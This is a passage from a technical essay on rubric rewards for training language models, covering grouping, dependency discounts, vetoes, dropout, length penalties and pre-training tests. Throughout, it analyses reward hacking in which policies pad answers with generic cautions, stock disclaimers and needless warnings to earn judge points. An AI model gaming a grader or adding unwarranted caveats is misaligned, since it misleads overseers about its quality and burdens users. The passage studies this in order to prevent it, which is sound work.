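In one training prompt, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what could be causing it. The original rubric had 32 criteria worth 233 points. ProRubric turned them into four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). The first group fails if, among other things, the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

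Grouping works by lowering the value of an isolated criterion. In a weighted sum, raising the chance of meeting a criterion from 0 to 1 always adds its full weight. In a group of $n$ independent criteria, where $p_j$ is the chance of meeting criterion $j$, doing the same for the first criterion adds

$$\tilde{w}_k \; p_2 \, p_3 \cdots p_n$$

points, before the division by the total weight. That is the weight of the whole group times the chance that the answer meets all the other criteria in it.

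Suppose a group of four criteria, worth 2 points each, earns points only if all four are met, and a stock sentence can meet one of them. If the policy independently meets each of the other three 30% of the time, adding the sentence is worth 8 × 0.3³, or about 0.2 points, compared with 2 if the criteria were scored separately. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the sentence is worth about 5.8 points. Grouping therefore removes most of the incentive for a weak policy to add a needless caveat, but greatly increases it for a strong one. The author of a correction rubric should group only criteria that a correction must meet to succeed.

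Failure clauses carry a similar risk. In the car accident rubric, the communication group fails if the answer doesn't end with a summary reinforcing the main safety message. That may suit a frightened patient, but the same clause in a correction rubric would make every answer repeat its warning.

The product in the formula describes the intended score, but no program computes it. The judge reads each paragraph and returns one yes or no. Judges do this poorly. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the most common type of undeserved credit was for compound criteria that were only partly met. An author can have the judge mark each criterion separately and multiply the marks afterwards, but then wrong rejections accumulate. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of met criteria, a perfect answer loses credit for a group of four about 19% of the time.

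### What the ablations show

The researchers compared several ways of combining the medical criteria, each with three training runs of Qwen3-4B. Coverage and appropriateness are the two HealthBench scores described earlier.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
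| Groups with the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

All six alternatives clearly beat the weighted sum, but we can't rank them because their averages lie between 34.5 and 36.9, while the three ProRubric runs alone ranged from 34.5 to 39.8. With another judge, GPT-5.6-luna, the groups with the original wording scored 22.4, slightly ahead of ProRubric at 20.3, and the weighted sum scored 14.4. In a model twice the size, the single score for the whole checklist reached 47.6 and ProRubric 45.8, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum.

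The partial-credit result matters most for correction rubrics. When the judge graded each group from 0 to 3 instead of passing or failing it, appropriateness was about the same, so these runs don't show that partial credit itself is at fault. In all six alternatives, no criterion earns points on its own. An author could still give half the points to a correction that names the danger but leaves out the consequence, as long as the judge grades the correction as a whole and a generic caution earns nothing. However, none of the runs tested partial credit for advisable flags.

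The failure clauses added 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. The test was also incomplete, because the researchers deleted only sentences with explicit failure wording.

Merging all the criteria into one group had a different drawback. In about two thirds of cases, all eight answers to a prompt received the same reward, so GRPO had no differences to learn from. The researchers suspect that this lowered coverage. A correction rubric with one large group would probably have the same problem on any prompt where the model rarely finds the error.

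### Where grouping falls short

ProRubric recovers less than half of the appropriateness that the weighted sum lost. One reason is that it still adds the group scores together. An answer to the car accident question that fails the emergency group can earn the other 174 of 233 points, or 75%. Extra material can also help complete another group, and the answers are still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. In a repeat of the training runs, ProRubric's appropriateness was 50.3 after 50 steps, when the weighted sum's had already fallen to 35.9, but ProRubric's fell to 35.3 by step 300.

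Judges who saw no rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric improved on the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33.1% of the medical comparisons it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80.2%.

On the general criteria used to compare domains, ProRubric beat the weighted sum by 7.5 points in science, compared with 13.3 in medicine. Keeping the science criteria separate or word for word recovered at most 3.2 points. The researchers think that long lists of required derivations overburden the judge unless someone first rewrites them as coherent groups. ProRubric also covered slightly less than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions where readers often want a complete list.

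Adding a separate criterion for scope and suitability to ProRubric's groups raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1, so it is still useful to specify what an answer should leave out when criteria are grouped.

### Discounts instead of strict conditions

Under a strict condition, if the judge misses a correction that is there, every criterion that depends on it earns nothing. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, therefore reduce the dependent points instead of always cancelling them.

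Their method, GEAR, uses a language model to mark which criteria depend on which others before training. If the parent criterion fails, a child with a weak prerequisite keeps a share $\lambda = 0.6$ of its credit and one with a strong prerequisite keeps 0.2. A third type, activation, means that the child applies only when the parent holds, so $\lambda = 0$. The judge gives each criterion a probability $p_i$ of being met, and the adjusted probability is

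$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \left( \hat{q}_j + (1-\hat{q}_j)\,\lambda_{ji} \right),$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of its parents. Suppose the judge is 90% sure that an answer has a warning above the list of tools, but only 10% sure that it says what the wall supports. With a strong prerequisite, the placement criterion counts for 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25 of its points. A plain sum would count 0.9.

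Activation conditions apply to penalties too. In an example from Lv and colleagues, a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should apply mainly when the answer gives clinical advice. Without that condition, a model loses points for omitting unnecessary disclaimers and learns to add them everywhere.

They trained two models on medical, writing and legal prompts and averaged the rubric scores.

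| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict conditions | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Strict conditions did worse than no conditions. In 300 human-labelled cases, they preserved 23.1% of the credit that answers deserved, compared with 64.8% for GEAR. This is surprising because a strict condition should leave credit alone when it holds. The average medical rubric had almost as many dependencies as criteria, so one wrong verdict may have removed credit for a whole chain of dependent criteria. A correction rubric with one or two conditions should be less vulnerable to such errors.

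Lv and colleagues also tested a simpler option, which was to write each condition into the text of the dependent criterion and keep the weighted sum. This raised the average over both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. A rubric author can therefore get about half of GEAR's benefit from wording such as "if the answer names the almonds, it also suggests another dessert".

These are mostly scores on the same kind of rubric the models trained on, so they can't show whether appropriateness fell as it did in the ProRubric experiments. People preferred GEAR's answers to those from the weighted sum in 72.9% of the comparisons without a tie, but they were judging how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric. The comparison also left out the untrained models.

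### Vetoes

A veto is a condition on the entire score. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by the verdicts on constraints against reward hacking, so a single violation reduces the reward to zero. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the final answer and the positive criteria.

Other points can't offset a veto, but this also means that a mistaken veto reduces the whole score to zero. Suppose the marathon plan earns 6 points and an advisable flag earns 2, and the judge wrongly vetoes the flag with probability $e$. The expected score with the flag is $8(1-e)$, which beats the 6 points for leaving it out only if $e$ is below 0.25. It is safer to reserve vetoes for stock disclaimers, which a judge can recognise without deciding whether the user needed a warning.

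A rubric's writer should check that a good answer meets a criterion before making it a condition or a veto. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes this check in its instructions for writing rubrics. If the reference answer fails an essential item, the writer must treat that item as wrong or unnecessary.

*CARE* cites an earlier method, rubric anchors, as another success with vetoes. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested Rubicon-Preview, an open model trained with rubric anchors. The model beat its base model on several open-ended benchmarks but did worse on IFEval and IFBench, which measure how well models follow instructions. Too much else differed between the two models to say whether vetoes contributed to either result.

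### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but removes a random part of the rubric at each training step. It scores all answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. The idea is that a model can't rely on a stock phrase if the criterion that rewards it is repeatedly removed.

GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 models' answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded their answers on separate benchmarks. Late in training, removing about half of the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. Removing 60% lowered the medical score to 27.7.

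Dropout mainly slowed a decline. The best medical scores during training were nearly the same with and without it (31.5 and 31.2), so a developer who stopped near the peak would have needed dropout less. But finding the peak takes regular checks with a strong judge. Almost all the results come from single runs.

Dropout makes the reward for caveats less regular but does not remove it. If dropout removes a share $\rho$ of the criteria at each step, every answer's expected lead over the others shrinks by the same factor, $1-\rho$, before GRPO rescales the scores. A caution that earned points under the full rubric therefore still earns them on average. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this irregularity as the intuition for why dropout helps, without claiming to have established it.

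Duplicate criteria weaken even that effect. If "see a doctor" satisfies three criteria and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, which raised the stronger judge's scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

The method has less room to work with on a correction rubric. It always keeps at least three criteria, so it can remove only two from a rubric of five. It may also remove the wrong one. If it removes the criterion for naming the almonds, the generic line about allergens scores as well as the real correction in that step. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that should never be removed, but they haven't tested this.

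## Length limits and length penalties

Grouping criteria did not stop ProRubric's answers from growing. Since every caveat adds words, a developer might try to control length directly. There are three ways to do this:

- A hard limit stops the answer after a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words).
- A length penalty lowers the training reward as the answer gets longer. In the simplest form, the reward is $r - \lambda\ell$, where $r$ is the rubric score, $\ell$ the length and $\lambda$ the charge per character.
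- A length adjustment corrects a reported score after the model has answered. It doesn't change the model, unless developers use the adjusted score to choose between versions.

### Longer answers and lower quality

Length is a plausible cause because answers grew in every run that Mahmoud and colleagues trained. In the medical run with the strong judge, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The table compares the four runs. The last column shows the fall in overall quality, rated without a rubric on a 7-point scale.

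| Run | Growth in length | Fall in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 4.1 times | 2.26 |
| Medicine, strong judge | 2.8 times | 0.95 |
| Science, weak judge | 2.4 times | 1.65 |
| Science, strong judge | 1.6 times | 0.31 |

Quality fell most in the run whose answers grew most, and least in the run whose answers grew least. But of the other two runs, the one whose answers grew more lost less quality, so length can't be the whole explanation.

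Longer answers also tended to meet more presence-based criteria, as described earlier. For absence-based criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues found a correlation with length of −0.005, indistinguishable from zero. This makes sense because extra text gives an answer more chances to include what a criterion asks for but doesn't help it avoid what a criterion prohibits.

These results fit two explanations. Length itself may do the harm by burying the advice that matters, in which case shorter answers should be better. Or the policy may add whatever earns points, with length as a by-product. In that case, a shorter answer could contain less material that is just as poorly chosen.

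### Halving the response limit

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by halving the response length limit while keeping the weighted sum unchanged. The medical answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1, a smaller change than the variation between repeated runs. Coverage of the rubric criteria fell slightly, from 32.1 to 30.4.

Grouping the same criteria did much better, with answers about 1.5 times as long as those written under the lower limit. The researchers also compared ProRubric with the weighted sum when both had a budget of 2,048 tokens. Judges who saw no rubric preferred ProRubric's answer in 83% of the medical comparisons where they picked a winner and 79% of the science ones, so its advantage doesn't depend on writing less.

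This is good evidence against length as the main cause, but an answer 42% shorter than 11,700 characters still has about 6,800, more than twice the length of the untrained model's answers. We don't know what would happen if training held answers to their original length.

A tighter limit may also disappoint. When space is scarce, a policy scores best by including whatever earns the most points per word, and generic cautions are short. For the user who wants to remove a wall, "Renovation can be dangerous, so consider consulting a professional" has 66 characters, while the full warning about the joists, the floor and the structural engineer has 158. If the caution earns 2 points and the correction 4, as in the invented rubric, the caution earns 3.0 points per 100 characters and the correction 2.5. If the policy finds the real danger only half the time, the correction's expected score drops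 to about 1.3 points per 100 characters. Under a tight limit, the policy would then drop attempts at a correction before it dropped the boilerplate.

### Adjusting the reported score

Length adjustments began with benchmarks in which a judge compares pairs of answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrected for judges' preference for longer answers by estimating which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been the same length.

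In 2026, OpenAI also began to adjust rubric scores for length. The system card for GPT-5.5, the safety and evaluation report released with the model in April, gives HealthBench scores with and without the adjustment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers "have more opportunities to satisfy positive rubric criteria", even when the extra text makes them less useful to patients and clinicians. It also notes that a longer answer may be better if the added information is valuable.

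OpenAI found the size of the adjustment by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitting a straight line. On HealthBench, the adjustment leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged. It subtracts 2.99 points on the 0–100 scale for every 500 characters beyond that, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
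|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest unadjusted score and the lowest adjusted one. The bonus for short answers raised GPT-5.3 Instant, which averaged 1,724 characters, from 47.9 to 49.6. That brought it level with GPT-5.1 Instant, whose unadjusted score was 2.9 points higher. The leaderboard on LLMReference's *HealthBench* page, which uses adjusted scores where available, lists a result from the GPT-5.6 preview of 55.6 before adjustment and 57.0 after, with an average of 1,764 characters. GPT-5.5 scored higher before adjustment but lower after it.

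The rates estimate how much a longer answer raises the score under each set of criteria. The rate is 3.92 points per 500 characters on HealthBench Hard, 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own uses, and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses the criteria that physicians agreed on. Extra text seems to add little to the score when the criteria are about the decision that matters for a particular user. But OpenAI's models already score about 95 on Consensus, so longer answers could not have raised their scores much.

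The same rate gives a rough estimate of how much of a training gain is due to length. In the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' model improved on HealthBench from 21.2 to 30.8, while its answers there grew from 2,067 characters to 3,444. With OpenAI's adjustment, the scores would be about 20.8 and 22.2, reducing the gain from 9.6 points to 1.4. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI fitted the rate to its own, much stronger models and has since updated its version of the benchmark. The linear adjustment also can't be extended indefinitely. At an average of 11,700 characters, as in the weighted-sum runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, it would lower the model's coverage score by 58 points, to far below zero.

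The length adjustment does little to discourage caveats. Suppose a caveat meets a criterion worth a tenth of a rubric's positive points, which adds 10 points to the answer's score on the 0–100 scale. The adjustment subtracts 2.99 points per 500 characters, so the caveat raises the adjusted score if it is shorter than about 1,670 characters. "Please consult a healthcare professional before making any changes to your treatment" lowers the adjusted score by only half a point through its length, so adding it raises the expected score if it has even a 6% chance of meeting that criterion. The adjustment removes only the average benefit of writing more, and a stock disclaimer that meets a criterion adds far more points per character than average.

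### A charge for each flag

A length penalty in the training reward could use a higher rate. Let $L$ be the penalty, in rubric points, for a flag as long as a specific correction, and suppose the answers to the ten invented requests differ in length only because of their flags. The selective policy raises three flags, so it scores $68 - 3L$ under the original criteria. The blanket policy raises ten flags. If each is a generic caution a fraction $s$ as long as a specific correction, the policy scores $70 - 10sL$. The silent policy stays at 60.

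| Charge $L$ | Silent | Selective | Blanket, equal length | Blanket, half as long | Blanket, a quarter as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 68 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 65 | 60 | 65 | 67.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 62 | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| 3 | 60 | 59 | 40 | 55 | 62.5 |

If all flags are equally long, any length penalty $L$ between 0.29 and 2.67 ranks the selective policy above both of the others. If the generic caution is half as long, the lower limit rises to 1. If it is a quarter as long, the blanket policy scores $70 - 2.5L$ and beats the selective policy at every value of $L$, because its ten cautions together contain fewer words than three real corrections.

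In general, the selective policy beats the blanket one only if

$$(10s - 3)\,L > 2,$$

and it beats the silent one only if $L < 8/3$. Both can hold only when $s$ is above 0.375. The two sentences about the wall give $s = 0.42$, which leaves a narrow range from about 1.7 to 2.67. The policy could escape even that by shortening its caution to "Please be careful", and training would reinforce the change because it saves points.

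A length penalty applies to every word, including necessary ones. A penalty for unwarranted flags leaves the selective policy's score at 68, but the length penalty deducts points for three correct flags. Once $L$ exceeds 2, each advisable flag loses more points than it gains, and a policy that maximises its score should drop those flags first. Ryu and colleagues' reward for precision is closer to what a rubric author wants, because it depends on how much of the answer is necessary and correct.

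A length penalty is more useful against long lists of guesses. In the hiking example, each of the ten warnings adds 0.4 points on average. Any penalty above that makes the list lower the score, while a specific, needed correction worth 4 points still easily raises it. The penalty also works well with stricter criteria, under which the blanket policy scores 62 before the penalty. Even if that policy's caution is a quarter as long as a correction, any $L$ between 0.8 and 2.67 ranks the selective policy first, the silent policy second and the blanket policy last.

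### Length penalties in GRPO

GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a length allowance that is the same for all of them cancels out. If a developer turned OpenAI's length adjustment into a training reward, the 2,000-character reference point would have no effect. An 800-character answer would score lower than an otherwise equal 700-character answer, even though both are already short.

The size of the per-character penalty can cancel out, as the size of a flag penalty did. If all the answers to a prompt have the same rubric score, their rewards differ only because of length, so even a tiny penalty has as much effect as a large one.

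A length penalty helps when every answer has earned full marks, since the shortest complete answer is probably the best. It does harm when every answer has missed a needed correction. If four shopping lists all overlook the almonds and score 6, the penalty reinforces the shortest list, and the policy learns to write less on the requests where it should check more carefully. A developer can avoid this by applying the penalty only to answers that make every needed correction, which includes all answers to prompts that need none.

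A policy can also make room for a caution by shortening something else. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* deleted the most important recommendation from medical answers, the reward fell by only 0.9 points on a 100-point scale. At OpenAI's HealthBench rate, saving 150 characters gains 0.9 points, so deleting a longer recommendation would raise the total. The two figures come from different rubrics, but together they suggest that a policy under a length penalty may cut the main advice and keep the disclaimer unless the rubric heavily penalizes that omission.

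### What a hard limit cuts off

Some answers need space because the model works out the correction as it writes. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured this by challenging models on answers they had already given. Qwen3-4B answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. After each answer, Lee replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and let the model respond freely up to a length limit. He then read its final choice from the probabilities it assigned to the four options.

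| Limit on the reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

If $a$ is the model's accuracy before the challenge, $m$ the share of wrong answers it corrects and $k$ the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,m - a\,k.$$

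Qwen3-4B started at about 66%. With a 96-token limit, correcting wrong answers added 4.2 points and abandoning right ones removed 5.5, a small net loss that could be chance. With a 1,024-token limit, the model abandoned more right answers, which removed 9.0 points, but it also corrected many more of its mistakes, which added 14.7.

The larger Qwen3-8B went from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.8. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen3-4B went from no change to a gain of 3.9 points. It abandoned 3.6% of its right answers under both limits. OLMo-2 7B, from another model family, also corrected more of its mistakes with the longer limit, but its net gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

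A limit of 256 tokens cut off 83% of Qwen3-4B's replies. In a separate run with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model's median reply was 396 tokens long, and one in ten exceeded 857. In the 256-token run, the complete replies corrected 46.7% of wrong answers and the truncated ones corrected 19.3%, though the complete replies may have been about easier questions.

This suggests that pairing a correction rubric with a tight length limit could remove corrections along with padding, because a model may have to work through a user's plan before it notices that the plan can't succeed. But the evidence is indirect. Lee's models were reconsidering their own answers rather than correcting a user, none had more than 8 billion parameters, and the limit applied only when he tested them. A model trained under the limit might learn to reach the correction in fewer words.

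Lee also turned off the Qwen models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons in a separate passage before it answers. With thinking mode on, a model could find the error in that passage and then state it in one sentence of its answer. A length limit is therefore safer if it applies only to the final answer, which is also the only text that OpenAI's adjustment counts.

A short length limit can mislead people testing a model. When Lee made OLMo-2 7B choose again without writing any reply, it never changed an answer, so it appeared unaffected by pressure. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers and corrected 33.7% of its wrong ones. Tests of how often a model catches mistakes should let it finish its reply, even if the product will show users something shorter.

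## Testing a rubric before and during training

A rubric's author can find many of its faults before training starts. The simplest test needs only the judge and some answers from the untrained model. The author edits each answer the way a policy might, has the judge score it again, and checks whether the change in score matches the change in quality.

### Editing answers and watching the score

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran the edit test described earlier under several versions of the reward, and also trained models on each version. The table compares the results. Those for the edits are changes in reward on a 100-point scale, and the last column gives appropriateness after training. The untrained model scored 54.1 on appropriateness.

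| Reward | Name an item without analysis | Add a needless high-risk test | Delete the key advice | Appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +7.3 | +0.3 | −0.9 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with a scope criterion | +3.0 | −4.6 | −0.5 | 34.2 |
| Groups with the original wording | −0.3 | −1.4 | −0.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | +1.8 | −2.7 | −1.1 | 36.3 |
| One score for the whole checklist | +1.4 | −4.5 | −1.2 | 36.7 |
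| ProRubric | +2.2 | −5.8 | −2.2 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with a scope criterion | −3.9 | −9.4 | −0.2 | 43.1 |

A paraphrase with the same meaning raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.7 points, so changes of about that size are weak evidence of a real effect. ProRubric's +2.2 for naming an item is also compatible with no effect, because its 95% interval is −0.1 to +4.5.

The reward that gave the most credit for a bare mention produced the least appropriate model, and the reward that deducted the most for additions produced the most appropriate. The other five ended within three points of one another, in an order that the edits don't explain. The test therefore seems good at catching a bad rubric but poor at choosing between decent ones, though this comparison covers only one subject and one small model.

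No version deducted more than 2.2 points for deleting the key advice. Perhaps other parts of the answer often implied the same advice, or the original advice had earned little credit. A correction rubric should deduct the full weight of a required correction when it is deleted. If it doesn't, the author should fix the rubric before testing anything else.

The same edits can test a single criterion, such as the added one for scope and suitability. The training judge marked it unmet for 54.0% of the untrained model's answers and 56.3% of paraphrases. Deleting the key sentence raised the rate only to 57.1%, while adding terms from the checklist raised it to 81.7%. The criterion therefore penalizes padding but barely penalizes missing advice. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the judge's "unmet" verdicts on the untrained model's answers and found 52.0% of them unwarranted. A criterion can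 evidently improve training even when many individual answers are wrongly marked as failing it.

### Adding one caution to every answer

The basic edit for testing a correction rubric is to append the same cautionary paragraph to every answer, such as "Every situation is different, so please check these details and consult a professional before you act." The paragraph doesn't depend on the request, so a sound rubric should not reward it.

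The table shows the average change in points per answer when the author adds it to the silent policy's answers to the ten invented requests.

| Rubric | Owed (2 requests) | Advisable (3 requests) | No flag needed (5 requests) | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +2 | +2 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Original with a 2-point penalty | +2 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Stricter criteria | 0 | +0.7 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Stricter criteria with a 2-point penalty | 0 | +0.7 | −2 | −0.8 |

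The second row shows why the author should look at each grade separately. The overall average is zero, but the paragraph raises the score on half the requests, and training on those requests would reinforce adding it.

The rubric's author also needs a control for length. If a neutral passage of the same length, such as a restatement of the request, raises the score equally, the judge is rewarding length rather than caution. The added passages must match in length. When ProRubric compared material appended to an answer with material worked into it, unequal amounts produced differences of up to 31 points between domains. Those differences disappeared when the amounts were equal. In medicine, the reward then rose by 41.4 points for appended material and 40.3 for integrated material, though only 35 cases allowed a fair match.

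Three more edits check whether the rubric can distinguish a real correction from a substitute:

- Replace the specific correction with a generic caution. The answer should lose all or nearly all of the points for the correction.
- Insert a specific warning from another prompt, such as the one about almonds, into the answer about removing a wall. It should earn nothing. If it does earn points, the judge is crediting anything that sounds specific.
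- Move the correction from the top of the answer to the bottom. The score should fall only if the rubric has a criterion for placement.

These tests take an afternoon, but they cover only the tricks the author has thought of. They also change one thing at a time, while training can change the whole answer. A rise in score doesn't always predict harm, as the writing results showed.

### Having a model search for loopholes

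RubricArmor, the method from Yang and colleagues, automates the search by having a language model write an answer meant to get full marks despite a serious defect. The judge scores the answer, and a separate check confirms that the defect is real. The system then revises the rubric, and keeps the revision only if the bad answer now scores lower and a review shows that the other valid criteria are intact. It stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

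Deliberately trying to exploit the rubric seems to help. Averaged over nine test sets, rubrics written directly by a model gave the better of two answers the higher score 70.1% of the time. Writing trial answers without trying to exploit the rubric raised this to 72.8%, and the full method, which does try to exploit it, reached 77.1%.

To find caveat inflation, the method needs to count any addition that raises the score without improving the answer as a successful attack. It currently counts an attack as successful only if the answer earns full marks, so it would miss a stock caution that lifts a mediocre answer from 6 points to 8 out of 10. In the main experiments, the same model wrote the attacks, confirmed the defects and repaired the rubric, so a defect that it doesn't detect would probably survive every round.

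### Matching clean prompts to flawed ones

Editing shows what the rubric rewards, but the author also needs to know how the model behaves on requests with and without errors. The most informative test uses pairs of nearly identical requests, only one of which contains an error.

*RPCBench*, published in September 2026, includes 400 such pairs. In the clean version of one pair, the user wants brunch at ten on Sunday morning and asks whether a restaurant will be open. In the flawed version, the user says the restaurant is closed on Sundays and asks for alternatives, although the data supplied to the model list Sunday hours from 7:00 to 14:30. The 11 models caught the problem in 49.45% of flawed requests, and the 24 false alarms mentioned earlier were 0.55% of the answers to clean requests.

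In these pairs, a model flagged the flawed request but not its clean version 49.05% of the time. A model that objected to everything would have a perfect detection rate, and one that never objected would have a perfect false-alarm rate, but both would score 0% on this combined measure.

*RPCBench* counts a false critique only when an answer identifies a problem with the request. "Check the opening hours before you go" probably wouldn't count, so a model could add such a line to every answer and still appear to make almost no false critiques. A test for caveat inflation should count every unneeded caution on clean prompts, including cautions that don't claim the user is wrong.

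*FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly low rate of wrong corrections in 20 models that answer questions about images. Each conversation starts with three questions that describe something in the image correctly, followed by seven that repeat a false description, such as calling a train a bus. The models wrongly corrected about 1% of the accurate descriptions. They corrected about 56% of errors about what the object was, 41% of those about a visible property and 15% of those about its location.

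Ma and colleagues don't count a missing correction as an error, because the model may still answer the user's main question. Many of these corrections are advisable but not required, so the low rates don't necessarily show that the models failed. However, the accurate descriptions always come first, so the benchmark can't show whether a model that has started correcting a user will then correct true statements.

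Neither group trained its models on a correction rubric, so a low false-alarm rate before training doesn't predict the rate afterwards. In the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, training more than doubled the share of disclaimer criteria that the model met. The rubric's author therefore has to repeat the test during training, on clean prompts that aren't in the training set.

A few hundred clean prompts are enough to give a useful warning that false critiques have increased. A model that starts at *RPCBench*'s rate of 0.55% would produce about one false critique in 200 clean prompts. Five or more would occur by chance in only about 0.5% of tests, so five can serve as the warning threshold. If the true rate has risen to 5%, a test with this threshold will detect the increase about 97% of the time. Mild cautions may be more common to begin with, so they should have a separate threshold.

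### Flag precision and recall

Precision is the share of a policy's flags that are right. Recall is the share of requests warranting a flag that get one from the policy. If a flag counts as right when it is owed or advisable, five of the ten invented requests warrant one.

| Policy | Flags raised | Right | Precision | Recall | False alarms on clean requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0% |
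| Blanket | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Selective | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0% |

Caveat inflation appears as rising recall and falling precision, so detecting it requires measuring both. Recall alone would make a policy that flags everything look ideal, while precision alone would favor a policy that raises only one obvious flag.

This count overstates how well the blanket policy does because it accepts a generic caution wherever some flag was warranted. If a flag counts as correct only when it names the actual problem, the blanket policy's precision and recall both fall to zero, while the selective policy's stay the same. Both counts are worth tracking because a growing gap between them means the policy is adding cautions in the right places without identifying what is wrong.

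Recall on owed corrections should also be reported separately. The selective policy's overall recall of 0.6 comes from raising two of three advisable flags but making only one of two owed corrections, and missing an owed correction is the more serious failure.

Precision depends heavily on the mix of prompts. If the test set had only one clean request instead of five, the blanket policy's precision would rise from 0.5 to 0.83 with no change in its behavior. The false-alarm rate on clean requests doesn't have this problem, and the author can use it to estimate precision in ordinary use. If a share $b$ of real requests warrants a flag, the policy's recall is $R$ and its false-alarm rate is $a$, then

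$$\text{precision} = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)\,a}.$$

Suppose 5% of real requests warrant a flag, and the policy has a recall of 0.6. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, its precision is only 0.39, so most of the warnings users see are unnecessary. With *RPCBench*'s false-alarm rate of 0.55%, its precision would be 0.85. A false-alarm rate that looks small on a test set can still lead users to ignore warnings.

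### Other measurements at each checkpoint

Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. At each checkpoint, the rubric's author can measure how often answers meet criteria that a generic caution could satisfy and how often they meet criteria that require finding the error. If only the first rate rises, the model is probably learning to add generic cautions.

Scoring the model on a different rubric helps show whether the habit of adding caveats has spread. On HealthBench, which Mahmoud and colleagues did not use for training, their model's success on disclaimer criteria rose from 45.4% to 56.2%, while its success on constraints about what an answer must not contain fell from 73.9% to 69.4%.

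Comparing the same prompts over time is important. When Mahmoud and colleagues pooled all prompts and checkpoints, higher rubric scores seemed unrelated to false claims, or even associated with fewer of them. Within each prompt, higher scores were associated with more false claims, but pooling hid this trend because hard prompts had both lower scores and more errors.

Some criteria should be kept out of the training reward and graded by a second judge from another model family. They are most useful early in training, because most of the fall in appropriateness in the ProRubric experiments came within the first 50 steps. In those experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked some of the physicians' criteria as unmet, and a judge from the training judge's own family credited 27.5% of these for the untrained model and 44–46% after training with the weighted sum. Such growing disagreement suggests that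 the answers increasingly suit one family of judges.

Judges who see no rubric can catch faults that the rubric leaves out. The rubric's author should check how often they disagree with judges who use the rubric, and in which direction. In 304 of the 312 disagreements in the medical run with the strong judge, only the judges with the rubric preferred the trained model. Random error would have produced a more even split.

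The instructions for these judges matter because asking which answer is more complete favors a long list of cautions, while asking which is more concise favors leaving cautions out. For a correction rubric, it is better to ask which answer the user would rather have received, and to show each pair in both orders. Even then, two capable judges may disagree, as they did about the science answers in the ProRubric experiments.

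### Two signals for when to stop

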